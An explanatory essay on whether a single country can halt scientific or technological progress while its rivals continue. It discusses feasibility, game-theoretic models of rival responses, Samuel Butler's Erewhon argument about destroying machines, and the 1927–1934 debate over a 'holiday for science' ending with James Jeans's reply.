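# Whether one country can stop scientific and technological progress while its rivals continue

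## What a unilateral halt is and what would make it feasible

A unilateral halt is a decision by one country or company to stop a line of research, development or use without waiting for its rivals to do the same. For example, a government might close its laboratories in one field of science while rival governments keep theirs open. Supporters of a halt generally think the field is dangerous or immoral. Opponents answer that a country which stops alone only leaves the field to others. The physicist James Jeans made the broadest version of this argument in 1934, saying that a country which halted scientific progress would fall behind in industry, economic position, defence and culture.

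The answer conflates the claim that no country could stop with the claim that any country that did would regret it. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the other, and assessing either requires knowing exactly what the government has closed.

### Kinds of halt

A government can stop research, the search for new knowledge, by closing laboratories. It can instead allow research but stop development, the work of turning knowledge into something that functions, or allow both and forbid only use. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing, which makes changes to human DNA that children would inherit. The essay *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, notes that the proposal left laboratory research alone and covered only the creation of children from edited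 embryos, eggs or sperm. A single country could adopt the same limit. It would lose little knowledge and could start again quickly, since its scientists would still know how.

A halt can also be temporary or permanent. The Los Angeles Times (2019) described the gene-editing proposal as a temporary stop with no firm expiry, which makes it a moratorium, a halt meant to end at some date or when some condition holds. Relinquishment, the deliberate surrender of a technology for good, asks much more of a country. How much more depends on the country's lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present level. A country with a two-year lead that stops for six months still leads by eighteen months when it resumes, provided the halt itself does not speed the rival up. If it stops for three years, it resumes behind the rival, and a permanent halt would eventually erase a lead of any length.

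Halting one technology is likewise a smaller step than halting all of science, which is what Jeans had in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, while speeding up the ones that protect against them. A country that took this advice would keep most of its researchers at work, some of them on defences against whatever its rivals were building. A halt on all research would stop this defensive work along with the dangerous work.

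The effect of a halt also depends on who stops. When a company stops, its staff can move to a domestic competitor, and the country may lose nothing. A government can bind every company within its borders, but its scientists may go abroad, and governments seldom try to prevent this. According to *Undertaking Research in Other Countries* (Skene, 2007), few countries have laws that directly stop their nationals from doing overseas what they may not do at home, or from bringing back the products, unless the products pose a safety risk. A country that bans research can therefore usually still import the products and benefit from research done elsewhere (spillovers), which reduces its loss considerably. But this is a problem for a government that banned the research because it objected to the product.

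### Three tests of feasibility

Whether a country can do any of this is a question about feasibility, which philosophers have found hard to define. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, surveys what "could" might mean. Some writers count a proposal as feasible only if it requires no undue sacrifice, but Southwood objects that we may still be able to do something that requires a ruinous one. The objection matters here because people who say "we cannot stop" often mean that stopping would require giving up more than they are willing to. Similarly, Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, observes that people who call a proposal infeasible often mean that it is not feasible together with something else they value.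 For example, a country may be able to close its laboratories, but not while remaining a great power.

A more promising account, which Southwood once defended with Geoffrey Brennan, counts an action as feasible if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By that standard, closing its laboratories may be feasible for a government that has no intention of doing so. But the account has difficulty with agents who cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines a champion swimmer who would easily save a drowning man if he entered the water, but cannot enter it because he has a phobia of jellyfish. A legislature too frightened of a foreign rival to vote for any halt is in a similar position, and it is not obvious whether its fear makes the halt infeasible or is just timidity.

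A cruder scheme, adapted from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's work on alternatives to capitalism, is enough for practical purposes. *Compass Points* (Wright, 2006) separates achievability, whether anyone could put a proposal into practice, from viability, whether the proposal would keep producing the results that motivated it. Where there are rivals, viability splits in two, because a halt may collapse, or it may survive and do no good. A halt therefore faces three tests. It passes the test of adoption if those with authority over the field could gather enough support to order it. It passes the test of endurance if they could keep it up under pressure, as losses mount and rivals show off their results. It passes the test of effect if it achieves its purpose even though others continue.

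Whether a country adopts a halt depends partly on what people believe is possible. Wright remarks that beliefs about social limits help determine where those limits lie, unlike beliefs about a physical limit such as the speed of light. If every minister is convinced that no country can stop, their belief helps make it true.

The pressure that would test whether a halt can last is hard to measure. *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, a survey of researchers about Dutch plans to replace animal experiments, discusses the worry that strict rules send scientists abroad and make a country less competitive. *How ignoring the harm of killing undermines the ethical legitimacy* of animal research, a case study from Switzerland, notes that people raised similar worries about earlier reforms and that science continued anyway. This is mild reassurance at best about a complete halt, because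 stricter rules leave most of the work in place.

Whether a unilateral halt succeeds depends on its purpose. A country that stops because it thinks the work is wrong achieves its purpose by stopping, but one that wants a dangerous technology not to exist anywhere needs every capable country to stop. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes similarly between public goods that one state can supply alone, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, and "weakest link" goods, which need every state. The worldwide absence of a technology is a weakest-link good, as is the eradication of a disease, because one country that neglects the job can keep the disease going for everybody.

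American policy on embryonic stem cells shows that a restriction can be adopted and last for years without reducing the total amount of research. In 2001 the federal government limited its funding of research on these cells, which scientists ordinarily obtain by destroying human embryos, and it kept the limits until 2009. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* reports that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of such US research. The work moved to American states and foreign countries with friendlier rules and more money. The policy failed if its purpose was to reduce research, but it succeeded if its purpose was to keep federal money out of work that many taxpayers thought wrong. The case is limited evidence because it concerned a limit on funding, not a ban, and the study attributes the result more to mitigating circumstances than to any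 inherent weakness in such policies.

### Relative and absolute loss

A country that maintains its halt suffers an absolute loss if it ends up worse off than it would have been without the halt, whatever happens to its rival. It suffers a relative loss if it falls behind the rival, even if it is no worse off than before.

An invented example shows the difference between an absolute and a relative loss. Two countries each have an income of 100, and both would reach 130 in ten years. If one halts and reaches only 115 while the other reaches 130, the country that halted is richer than it was, but it has 15 less than it would have had and 15 less than its rival. If both halted and reached 115, each would have the absolute loss but neither would fall behind. The country that halted alone might instead import all it needed and still reach 130, while its rival, as the sole producer, reached 140.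 It would then have a relative loss of 10 and no absolute loss.

How much a relative loss matters depends on who the rival is. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state will welcome an increase in the power of another state that it regards as an ally. Against a likely enemy, relative power matters a great deal because it may decide a war, and having grown richer beforehand would do little to make up for losing that war.

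### How rivals respond

So far we have assumed that the rivals continue. Whether they would is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If two countries can each either stop or continue, there are four possible outcomes, which each country can rank from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table gives three rankings that lead to very different advice.

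| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both stop | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It stops alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does best if it continues while its rival stops. If the rival stops, continuing has a payoff of 4 and stopping has a payoff of 3. If the rival continues, the payoffs are 2 and 1. Continuing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument needs only the order of each player's own payoffs, not a comparison between players. Two countries can therefore face this dilemma even if they care only about their absolute losses and not about who is ahead.

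A country that stops alone does badly in this game. Moving first does not help, because a rival that sees the laboratories close gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. Repeating the game does help a conditional halt, one that begins or continues only if named rivals also stop. Suppose the payoffs are amounts and the game continues after each round with probability *p*, which game theorists call the "shadow of the future". If both countries stop, and each will resume for ever once the other cheats, each can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*). A country that cheats at once gets 4 now and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Stopping is at least as good as cheating when *p* is one half or more. This result depends on the threat to resume, because the rival of a country that has stopped for good gets 4 in every round by continuing and has no reason to stop.

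Jervis argues that states compete mainly because they fear a rival will exploit their restraint, the outcome with the worst payoff (1) in the table. He also argues that a state that can withstand being exploited may wait and see what the other side does. A country with a long lead is in that position, so it can try a halt for a while with little risk, even if it expects its rivals to continue.

People who reason about rivals do not always consider all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would.

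The stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, swaps the top two payoffs. Hunters who stay together catch a stag, while one who goes after a hare eats less well and leaves the others with nothing. (In the original story, the hare hunter's meal does not depend on what the others do. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, allows that the meal may be a little better when no one else hunts hare, as in the table, without changing the underlying problem.) Each country now prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues. If one country visibly stops first, its rival gets 4 for stopping too and 3 for continuing, so the rival also stops and the halt becomes mutual.

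If the country can't see what its rival is doing, it has to gamble. With the payoffs in the table again read as amounts, it should stop only if it thinks there is at least a one in two chance that the rival will stop. If stopping alone would be a disaster, with a payoff of −3 instead of 1, the required probability rises to five in six. Verification, or checking that the other party has really stopped, is therefore very valuable in a stag hunt, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival has stopped doesn't change the country's best choice. Jervis recommends inspection, and also dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones so that neither side risks much on any single step. He concedes that inspectors can't determine what the next government will want.

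The two countries may rank the outcomes differently. One may be a stag hunter, which prefers to stop if the other does, while the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that one player with prisoner's dilemma preferences is enough to produce the bad result, because it will continue whatever the other does, and the stag hunter, knowing this, will continue too.

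Chicken differs from the other two games because the worst outcome is for both countries to continue. A country that expects its rival to continue therefore does best to stop, for a payoff of 2 rather than 1, whereas in the other games the same expectation is a reason to continue. As Jervis notes, each side has reason to convince the other that it will never back down, and a country that visibly fears the joint outcome encourages its rival to continue. The ranking also makes sense only if the country's own restraint would avert the disaster, which it would not if the rival could cause it alone.

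A rival's ranking is often partly explained by the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others feel less safe and respond in kind. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened every other state with a coast. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes how states that seek only security, and whose aims are compatible, end up in a spiral of competition anyway. If a rival keeps its laboratories open chiefly out of fear, a one-sided halt removes some of that fear, and the rival may choose to slow down too. But the same halt gives a rival that wants superiority for its own sake a chance to get ahead. The two kinds of rival are hard to tell apart from outside, since both are building. Jervis thinks governments make mistakes in both directions. Those that overlook the dilemma take every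 defensive measure for aggression, while those that apply it too readily may treat an aggressor as merely afraid, as he believes the British did with Hitler.

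## Samuel Butler's case for destroying machines, 1863–1872

The English writer Samuel Butler imagined a country that stopped technological progress alone and kept to its decision for centuries. He began working out the idea while farming sheep in New Zealand, where he arrived in October 1859, at about the time Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The book fascinated him, and in December 1862 he explained it in a dialogue for the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper (reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). One speaker gives the example of the cats that settlers had brought to the province. The cats had multiplied by eating quail, and he predicts that when prey runs short, famine will kill the weaker and less cunning ones and leave the strongest to breed. "The great agent in this development of life has been competition," he says. Six months later Butler applied the same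 reasoning to machines.

### The 1863 letter

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the *Press* of 13 June 1863 signed "Cellarius", begins with the speed of mechanical progress. Machines had gone from the simple lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while plants and animals had barely changed. Butler thought machines developed much as species do, but through people keeping and copying the useful ones rather than through natural selection. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to serve machines as intellect has served humanity.

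From this he concluded that machines would eventually rule the world, and that man would be to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He did not expect them to be cruel, because they would need people to feed and repair them, and he says we treat our own cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness". Even so, he called for a war to the death to destroy every machine of every sort and return humanity to its primeval condition.

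Butler foresaw the objection that destroying the machines was impossible. If it is, he says, this only proves that the mischief is done and we are already slaves. The retort is clever, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to stop, because stopping would still be impossible. Butler also treats humanity as a single agent. He appeals to the "well-wisher of his species" and does not ask what would happen to a country that destroyed its machines while its neighbours kept theirs.

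### The argument of the Erewhonian professor

Butler recalled in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that he had rewritten and enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865. He then expanded it again for the novel, published in 1872. The narrator of *Erewhon* crosses a mountain range in an unnamed colony and finds a people about as advanced as Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century, but with a museum full of broken steam engines. He learns that several centuries earlier a professor's treatise had persuaded the country to destroy its machinery. Three chapters, beginning with *The Book of the Machines*, give his translation of the treatise.

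The professor first argues that nobody can say where the development of machines will end. When the earth was a hot ball with a cooling crust, an observer ignorant of science would have denied that consciousness could arise on it. Machines have little consciousness now, but a mollusc doesn't have much either. He adds that if apparently mechanical behaviour, such as that of a plant which closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, already involves some consciousness, the higher machines may have some too. If it involves none, then our own ancestors once had none, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones just as we did.

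This is a decent argument against anyone who is certain that machines will never think, but it doesn't show that they probably will. The professor bases that claim on the rate of change. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points out that machines have made their great strides in the last thousand and that the world may last another twenty million. He says he is not afraid of any existing machine, and even admits that the advanced ones he wants to destroy are harmless in themselves. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they are changing. His case therefore depends on rapid progress continuing, and he offers little support for this beyond the progress already made.

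Finally, he argues that people come to depend on machines, so stopping does more harm the longer they wait. He thinks humanity would be extinct in six weeks if all machines and all knowledge of mechanics vanished at once. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food. Because complete destruction would be fatal, he makes a more moderate proposal than in the 1863 letter. He asks people to destroy as many machines as they can do without, and to do it before that number shrinks further.

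Some of the professor's friends say that machines cannot reproduce. He replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce, so machines may have one that includes people. Others say that machines survive only by serving us and must therefore remain our servants. He replies that a servant can become a master too gradually for anyone to notice.

The professor has a much weaker answer to people who don't mind being surpassed by machines. They argue that the change may take ten thousand years or more, that it will be too gradual to hurt anyone, and that people will have better food and cheaper clothing under the machines. They see no reason to refuse these benefits because someone else gains more. The professor replies only that he has nothing in common with such people and would lose all self-respect if he believed that his race could be surpassed.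 This assumes that being surpassed while living comfortably is bad, which is the point in dispute, so it gives anyone who doesn't share his horror no reason to support a ban.

### Competition as the engine of progress

The professor's treatise also explains why machines improve so fast. He concedes that, materially, those who use machinery wherever it is profitable seem to do best. Animals, he says, progress by struggling with one another, so that the weaker die and the stronger breed. Machines cannot struggle, so they have "got man to do their struggling for them". A man prospers, or thinks he does, as long as he encourages good machines and scraps bad ones. If he neglects this, he is "left behind in the race of competition", and will be uncomfortable in various ways and may die.

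Without the suggestion that machines arrange all this, Butler's argument is a plausible account of how a society could end up somewhere none of its members wanted to go. Two mill owners, for example, may not care whether looms will one day rule the earth, but each buys the better loom because the other will buy it if he does not. Each round of buying pays engineers to design a still better loom. If one owner stops buying on principle, he will not slow this down much, because he will go bankrupt and his customers will go to the other.

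The passage therefore gives both the reason for a ban and the reason a ban is hard to keep. Competition removes anyone who stops voluntarily, so only a rule that binds every competitor could work. But competition also removes anyone who obeys the rule while others break it. In the short run this is a prisoner's dilemma. The distant danger gives no one a reason to stop alone, because he would be poorer now and his descendants would still face the machines that everybody else had built.

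Butler leaves it unclear who is competing. The professor speaks of "man", which could mean a workman, a firm or a nation. The difference matters because a government can bind all the mill owners in its own country, so that none of them falls behind another, but it cannot bind those in other countries. The professor proposes a law for his own country alone and says nothing about foreign competitors.

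### The case for machines as limbs

Only one writer in Erewhon seriously answered the treatise, arguing that machines are detachable parts of the human body rather than a rival race. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and a country that destroys its machines cuts off its own limbs. The writer called man a "machinate mammal" and held that civilisation and machinery had developed together.

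The second writer has the opposite fear, that machines will make people's powers so equal that the struggle between them slackens, and that people of poor physique will survive and pass it on to their children. Both writers assume that a race improves only by struggling, but they disagree about whether machines intensify the human struggle or relieve it. Presumably machines can do either, since a better loom may ruin a rival manufacturer and also clothe someone who would otherwise have frozen.

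Butler had made the case for machines as limbs seven years earlier in "Lucubratio Ebria", a second article for the *Press*. The article rejects the opinion of "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself. It also goes further than the writer in the novel, claiming that people who stop inventing become as fixed in their habits as ants and bees. This is the closest Butler comes to predicting that a country that stops inventing will stagnate. His example is China, where he supposed civilisation had stopped changing because the Chinese had failed to invent new "limbs". He gives no evidence for this claim, which reflects Victorian opinion more than it describes China.

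### How far Butler meant it

Butler published the novel anonymously in March 1872, and some reviewers took the chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. On 11 May he wrote to Darwin to explain. He called the theory that machines will supplant mankind "obviously absurd", and said he had first developed it "for mere fun" and put it in the book to show how easy it is to be plausible. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the first printing had sold out by the end of May, and a second edition followed in July. In its preface Butler again denied laughing at Darwin, and hinted that his target was the misuse of analogy in another book, which he declined to name.

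Butler had an obvious motive for reassuring a man he admired, but *Erewhon* supports what he said. Just after the chapters on machines, the narrator says that the Erewhonians are "easily led by the nose" and will sacrifice common sense to logic whenever a philosopher tells them to, and he gives the ban as one example. The essayist Augustine Birrell, whose praise appears at the front of a later printing, called the book a "shrewd and biting satire on modern life and thought".

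Some readers have taken at least part of the argument seriously. According to the web page *darwin among the machines*, the American critic Lewis Mumford discounted only the 1863 letter's closing call for destruction. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, finds that at least three authors, including Butler, wrote about such machines at length in the twenty years after 1860. The mathematician Alan Turing later cited *Erewhon* when he considered whether machines might take control. It would be wrong to cite Butler as an advocate of a halt, but the premises of the professor's argument may still be hard to reject, even if Butler thought its conclusion absurd.

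### How the Erewhonians stopped

The professor asked the country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the previous three hundred years and to forbid any more. He would have preferred five hundred years but was willing to compromise. The parties then argued for several years about a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous and set the limit at 271 years, just long enough for the ban to cover it.

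A cutoff date is easy to apply because an inspector needs to know only how old an invention is, not whether it might one day become conscious. But an invention's age has little to do with its danger. The law banned the mangle, which posed no obvious threat to the human race, but allowed designs that were 272 years old. Since the professor feared improvement rather than the machines that already existed, the ban on new inventions served his purpose better than the destruction of existing ones. Without the ban, people could have reinvented the machines that had been destroyed.

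The ban had won the country's support, but it caused misery, and a reaction against it nearly succeeded. The machinists and the anti-machinists fought for many years, and the war is said to have killed half the population. The Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion at the Erewhonian university insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in the art of war during the fighting. The anti-machinists agreed, and several new weapons resulted. The anti-machinists won and wiped out every trace of opposition.

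Butler seems to enjoy the inconsistency, but the professors had a point. An army that renounced machinery while its enemy kept it would probably have lost the war, and the ban with it. The competition that the treatise describes continued even during the war to end it, and the anti-machinists could safely disarm only when they had nobody left to fight. Half the population died to avert a danger that, by the estimate of the professor's contented opponents, was at least ten thousand years away.

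### What kept the ban in force

After the war the victors wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and all the treatises on mechanics. The law treated inventors as if they had typhus fever, and illness is a crime in Erewhon. When a magistrate finds a watch in the narrator's pocket, he looks at it with hatred and takes the narrator to the museum to show him others like it.

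Geography mattered at least as much. High mountains hide the country from the European settlers on the coast, and none of the tribespeople beyond the range had crossed it for ages. The narrator mentions no foreign trade or hostile neighbour in his history of the ban. The Erewhonians had other nations around them some two thousand five hundred years before his visit, when they were plundering the few they had not already conquered.

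Before the ban, the Erewhonians' mechanical knowledge was far ahead of Victorian England's. By the time the narrator arrives, they have fallen six or seven centuries behind without noticing. Yet he finds them healthy and well fed, living in handsome towns surrounded by well-tended fields. Apart from the terrible harm done by the war, little in his description suggests that they are worse off. Falling behind did them no harm because nobody undersold them or threatened them with better weapons.

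The ban outlasted the fear that produced it. About two hundred years before the narrator's visit, feelings cooled, and machines became a subject for antiquarians. Scholars hunted for surviving fragments and wrote countless treatises on what each machine had been for, with no more thought of using them than an English antiquarian has of using flint arrowheads. Offences had become so rare that the authorities could forgive a foreigner for having a watch. By then the Erewhonians had recovered much of the knowledge that their ancestors burned, and they kept the ban mostly out of habit and because they had no pressing reason to give it up. A serious foreign threat would have given them a reason, but antiquarians with rusty cylinders might not have been able to rebuild an industry in time to meet it.

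The ban did not fully achieve the professor's aim. He feared that machines would supersede mankind, but the Erewhonians had stopped only their own machines. Europeans across the mountains were still building railways and steamships, and if he was right, the danger to everyone was growing there.

In the last chapter the narrator, who has escaped to England, proposes to go back. He invites subscriptions of at least fifty thousand pounds for a company that will send a steamer and armed boats up a river into Erewhon. The company will persuade the inhabitants to emigrate to Queensland and sell their labour to sugar planters, who will also instruct them in religion. The narrator would welcome resistance, because the Erewhonians "have no gunpowder" and the expedition could capture as many as it likes. Butler is satirising the trade in Pacific island labourers, and he has the narrator quote a report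 in *The Times* of January 1872 about Polynesians in Queensland. The military calculation is still quite realistic. James Jeans later argued that Erewhon survived only because it had no competitors, and the narrator estimates that a single steamer with two or three guns could defeat it.

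## The proposed holiday for science and James Jeans's reply, 1927–1936

Butler never meant anyone to stop inventing, but in 1927 Arthur Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, suggested, more or less seriously, closing every physical and chemical laboratory for about ten years. He was preaching in Leeds to members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which met in a different city each year to present new research to scientists and the public. People came to call his proposal a holiday for science, and they were still arguing about it in 1934, when James Jeans replied as the Association's president.

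### The Bishop of Ripon's proposal

The bishop thought that science was too successful. He believed that it was changing society faster than people could change themselves, and that slowing it down would let them catch up (Collins, 1978, *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes*). He said that people could get on very happily if aviation, wireless and television advanced no further. Time's *At Leeds* quotes his suggestion that scientists should put their energy into recovering "the lost art" of living together. According to The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927), he exempted physiological research, so he presumably wanted medicine to go on improving, though it is unclear how well that research could have continued during a ten-year halt in chemistry.

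He claimed only that the closure would "not necessarily" reduce human happiness outside scientific circles. He did not claim that one country could close its laboratories without falling behind the others, and he may not have had a single country in mind, since he spoke of every laboratory.

Most of the first replies did not address the bishop's argument. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said that the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going forty miles an hour. Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president that year, had just given an address defending Darwin's account of human origins. According to a newspaper report headed *No Rest*, he took the sermon as a bitter attack on it. The Spectator pointed out that the sermon did not mention Darwinism. It thought the holiday "not very practical", but called the idea behind it, that research had run ahead of moral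 improvement, highly respectable.

In a letter of 1930 the bishop protested that he had made the remark "with a broad smile", but by then people were discussing it regardless of his intent. Collins finds that after 1927 the Association's presidents were almost obliged to spend part of their addresses on the benefits of science. The historian Carroll Pursell, whom Collins quotes, thought that scientists had either vastly overestimated the support for a moratorium or hoped to gain something by attacking an idea that was already dead. Collins suggests that they were probably motivated by the need for a friendly public, since research increasingly depended on public money.

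### Machines and unemployment

The idea gained support after 1929, when mass unemployment gave people a new reason to blame machines. British unemployment peaked at 2,955,000 in January 1933. In the United States, as Kevles recounts in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* (1978), the press and clergy gave the moratorium more attention in the early years of the Depression than they had in the 1920s. The writer Stuart Chase told a New York audience that talking films had put ten thousand cinema musicians out of work. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, said that workers displaced by machines in the 1920s had found jobs in new industries, but that there were now no new industries to absorb displaced workers. Critics of the telephone company AT&T said that automatic dialling was eliminating thousands of operators' jobs while the company maintained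 its charges and its dividend.

In 1933 a committee set up by President Hoover warned of "grave maladjustments" unless mechanical invention slowed down or "social invention" speeded up. The bishop had wanted to slow mechanical invention, but most scientists who answered him preferred to speed up social invention.

No government declared a moratorium on science, but the slump stopped some research. Congress cut the budgets of the federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5 percent. Washington University in St Louis could not afford to equip all of its new physics building, so it turned the third floor into a children's skating rink. These cuts were unrelated to the bishop's reasons for proposing a holiday, and most research continued.

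Sir Alfred Ewing, a seventy-seven-year-old engineer, made the case against his own profession in his presidential address to the Association at York in 1932. He admitted to some disillusion with the progress of invention. *Man and Machinery*, a report in the Otago Daily Times, quotes him as saying that man was "ethically unprepared for so great a bounty" and had gained command of nature before he knew how to command himself. Ewing said machines had also taken away the joy of craftsmanship and left many people with an unemployment "more saddening than any drudgery". He mentioned species that had died out because their equipment for attack and defence was so efficient, and he recommended the lesson to the governments then negotiating disarmament in Geneva.

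Ewing largely agreed with the bishop about the problem but rejected his solution and had none of his own. When some leading citizens of York asked him for a public statement to guide action, he consulted his colleagues and, Collins reports, decided he could not produce a suitable one.

### Change without research

The psychologist William McDougall thought it was too late for a holiday to do much good. In a lecture published as *World Chaos* (1931), he called the bishop's suggestion, which he remembered as a holiday of at least half a century, impracticable. He argued that society would keep changing even if research stopped, because people would keep spreading and applying what they already knew. For example, nobody could take back the knowledge of birth control, which he expected to alter whole populations within a few generations. Radio and the cinema were only beginning to affect society,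 and large-scale machine production was still spreading through Russia, India and China.

McDougall also thought that people depended too heavily on machines to give them up, much as Butler's professor had argued. He estimated that if all India adopted Gandhi's ideal of hand production, its population would have to fall by about 200 million. But this is an objection to abolishing machines, which the bishop had not proposed.

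McDougall compared civilisation to an aeroplane in the middle of an ocean, with science as its engine, and said that cutting the engine could only end in disaster. The comparison doesn't fit his own argument that existing knowledge would keep society moving for generations. On that argument, a halt to research is more like ceasing to design new engines, and the aeroplane could still land. He conceded that a complete halt would slow the rate of change. The momentum of existing knowledge is a good reason to expect less relief from a holiday than the bishop hoped for, and a reason to doubt that a country taking one would suffer as quickly as Jeans would soon claim.

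### Jeans's argument

Jeans spoke in Aberdeen on 5 September 1934. He devoted most of his address to the philosophy of the new physics, and turned only near the end to the people who blamed science for unemployment and the danger of war. Even if their "most lurid suspicions" were justified, Jeans (1934), in *James Jeans addresses the British Association in 1934, Part 2*, thought it was not clear what anyone could do about it. He gave his reason in two sentences, which amount to the following argument:

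1. Scientific progress gives a country an advantage in industry, economic position, defence and culture.
2. If one country halts, its rivals will continue.
3. The country that halts will not recover the advantage it loses.
4. A halt therefore fails, even if the critics are right about the harm that science does.

Jeans called it "obvious" that a country which halted would soon fall behind in all four respects. People who long for a land without machines, like the one in *Erewhon*, forget, he said, that the Erewhonians did not have to compete for the world's trade with "highly organised scientific competitors", or to protect themselves against "bomb-dropping, blockade or invasion". He did not say that a country which fell behind could never catch up, but his argument would need some such premise to rule out a ten-year holiday, since a country that could easily catch up afterwards might think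 the holiday worth taking.

### The four losses

Jeans gave the most support to his claim about losses in industry and economic position, though he did so later in the address, when he discussed unemployment. Research, he said, produces labour-saving devices that put people out of work, but also discoveries that create new industries. He said that Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction, the radio waves that Maxwell predicted, and the Otto cycle used in petrol engines had each given work to millions. He put the economic value of Edison's work alone at three thousand million pounds.

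These examples show that science had made the world richer, but they are weaker evidence that a country must do the science itself. Otto was German and Edison American, yet their inventions had created many jobs in Britain. A country that closed its laboratories but kept its engineers could have reduced its loss by continuing to use foreign discoveries. It would still have lost something, because firms close to a discovery often reach the market first, and foreign patents cost money. But Jeans needed to show that such a country would fall behind "soon", and one with a large stock of unapplied knowledge might not.

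Jeans had a better case on defence. Britain imported much of its food, so blockade was a real threat, and a country with old aircraft could not count on an enemy with new ones to wait while it caught up. Foreign discoveries would be less help in defence because governments keep their best weapons secret. Jeans only listed the dangers that the Erewhonians had escaped, without spelling out this argument.

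Jeans's other remarks about war address whether science makes it worse. He argued that science improves both attack and defence in the long run, and that a deadlier war may be less likely to occur. Both claims assume that each side has the new science. A country that halted alone would lack both the better defence and the means to deter an attack, so the claims help to show that halting alone is dangerous. But if science favours neither attack nor defence, two enemies that both stopped would be about as safe as before.

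Jeans gave no argument for the loss in culture, although he called it "not least important". It is hard to say what falling behind in culture would mean. He then observed that the plays of Aeschylus and Sophocles still thrill us, while the scientific writings of Aristarchus and Ptolemy are "mere historical curiosities". If so, a country's drama does not go out of date when its physics does, and closing its laboratories would not necessarily make its plays worse.

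Jeans might have replied that science is itself part of culture. The biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins, his predecessor as president, had said in 1933 that science, rightly cultivated, was one of the humanities. A country without research would contribute less to that part of culture, but its people could still enjoy what others contributed. Jeans's audience had just done so, since he had spent much of his address explaining the ideas of Planck, Einstein, Bohr and Heisenberg, none of whom was British.

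### Rivals and lost time

Jeans did not argue in 1934 that Britain's rivals would continue their research, and he hardly needed to. The Soviet Union was carrying out its second five-year plan for industry. In Germany, Hitler had taken power the year before, and his government was expelling Jewish scholars from the universities. This badly damaged German science, but nobody could seriously have expected the government to close its remaining laboratories if Britain closed its own.

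The Soviet plans also bear on whether a country can make up lost ground, since that was their aim. The engineer A. P. M. Fleming told the Association in 1932 that science could accomplish all the industrial tasks the Soviet government had set itself. Another speaker asked why, if things were going so well, Russia admitted only visitors whom the government could show around. It was too early to tell who was right, but either way the plans were imposing severe hardship.

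Jeans's account of knowledge suggests that recovery would be possible. He said that each generation stands on the shoulders of the one before because people can pass on what they have learned. A country that reopened its laboratories after ten years could start from what its rivals had published, but it would be short of trained scientists and would have to find out for itself whatever its rivals had kept secret.

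A country that stopped research for ten years might regain its lost markets slowly and at some expense after resuming, but if war came during those years, it might be defeated before it could recover. The argument from defence therefore holds even if a country could eventually recover most of what it had lost, and Jeans would have done better to rely on it more heavily.

Jeans's conclusion still goes further than his premises support. Even if a country that halted science fell behind, the halt could be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm. Jeans claimed that it would make no difference if the critics' worst suspicions were true, but he never weighed the harms they suspected against the four losses.

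Jeans was still largely right about the harms that worried his critics most. A country that gave up scientific weapons would still face its enemies' bombs, and one that gave up labour-saving inventions might save some jobs but would lose others as foreign factories with better machines undersold its exports. A halt looks more promising against harms that a country does mainly to itself. For example, a nation that cared as much about craftsmanship as Ewing did might accept a lower income to preserve it, if it could still defend itself.

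### More science

Jeans had two further objections to a halt that do not depend on rivals. One was that nobody can control the direction in which science advances. A researcher in pure science does not know whether his work will lead to a labour-saving device or to a new industry. If this is right, a country can't stop only the research that will turn out to be harmful, and must either stop all research or put up with the results.

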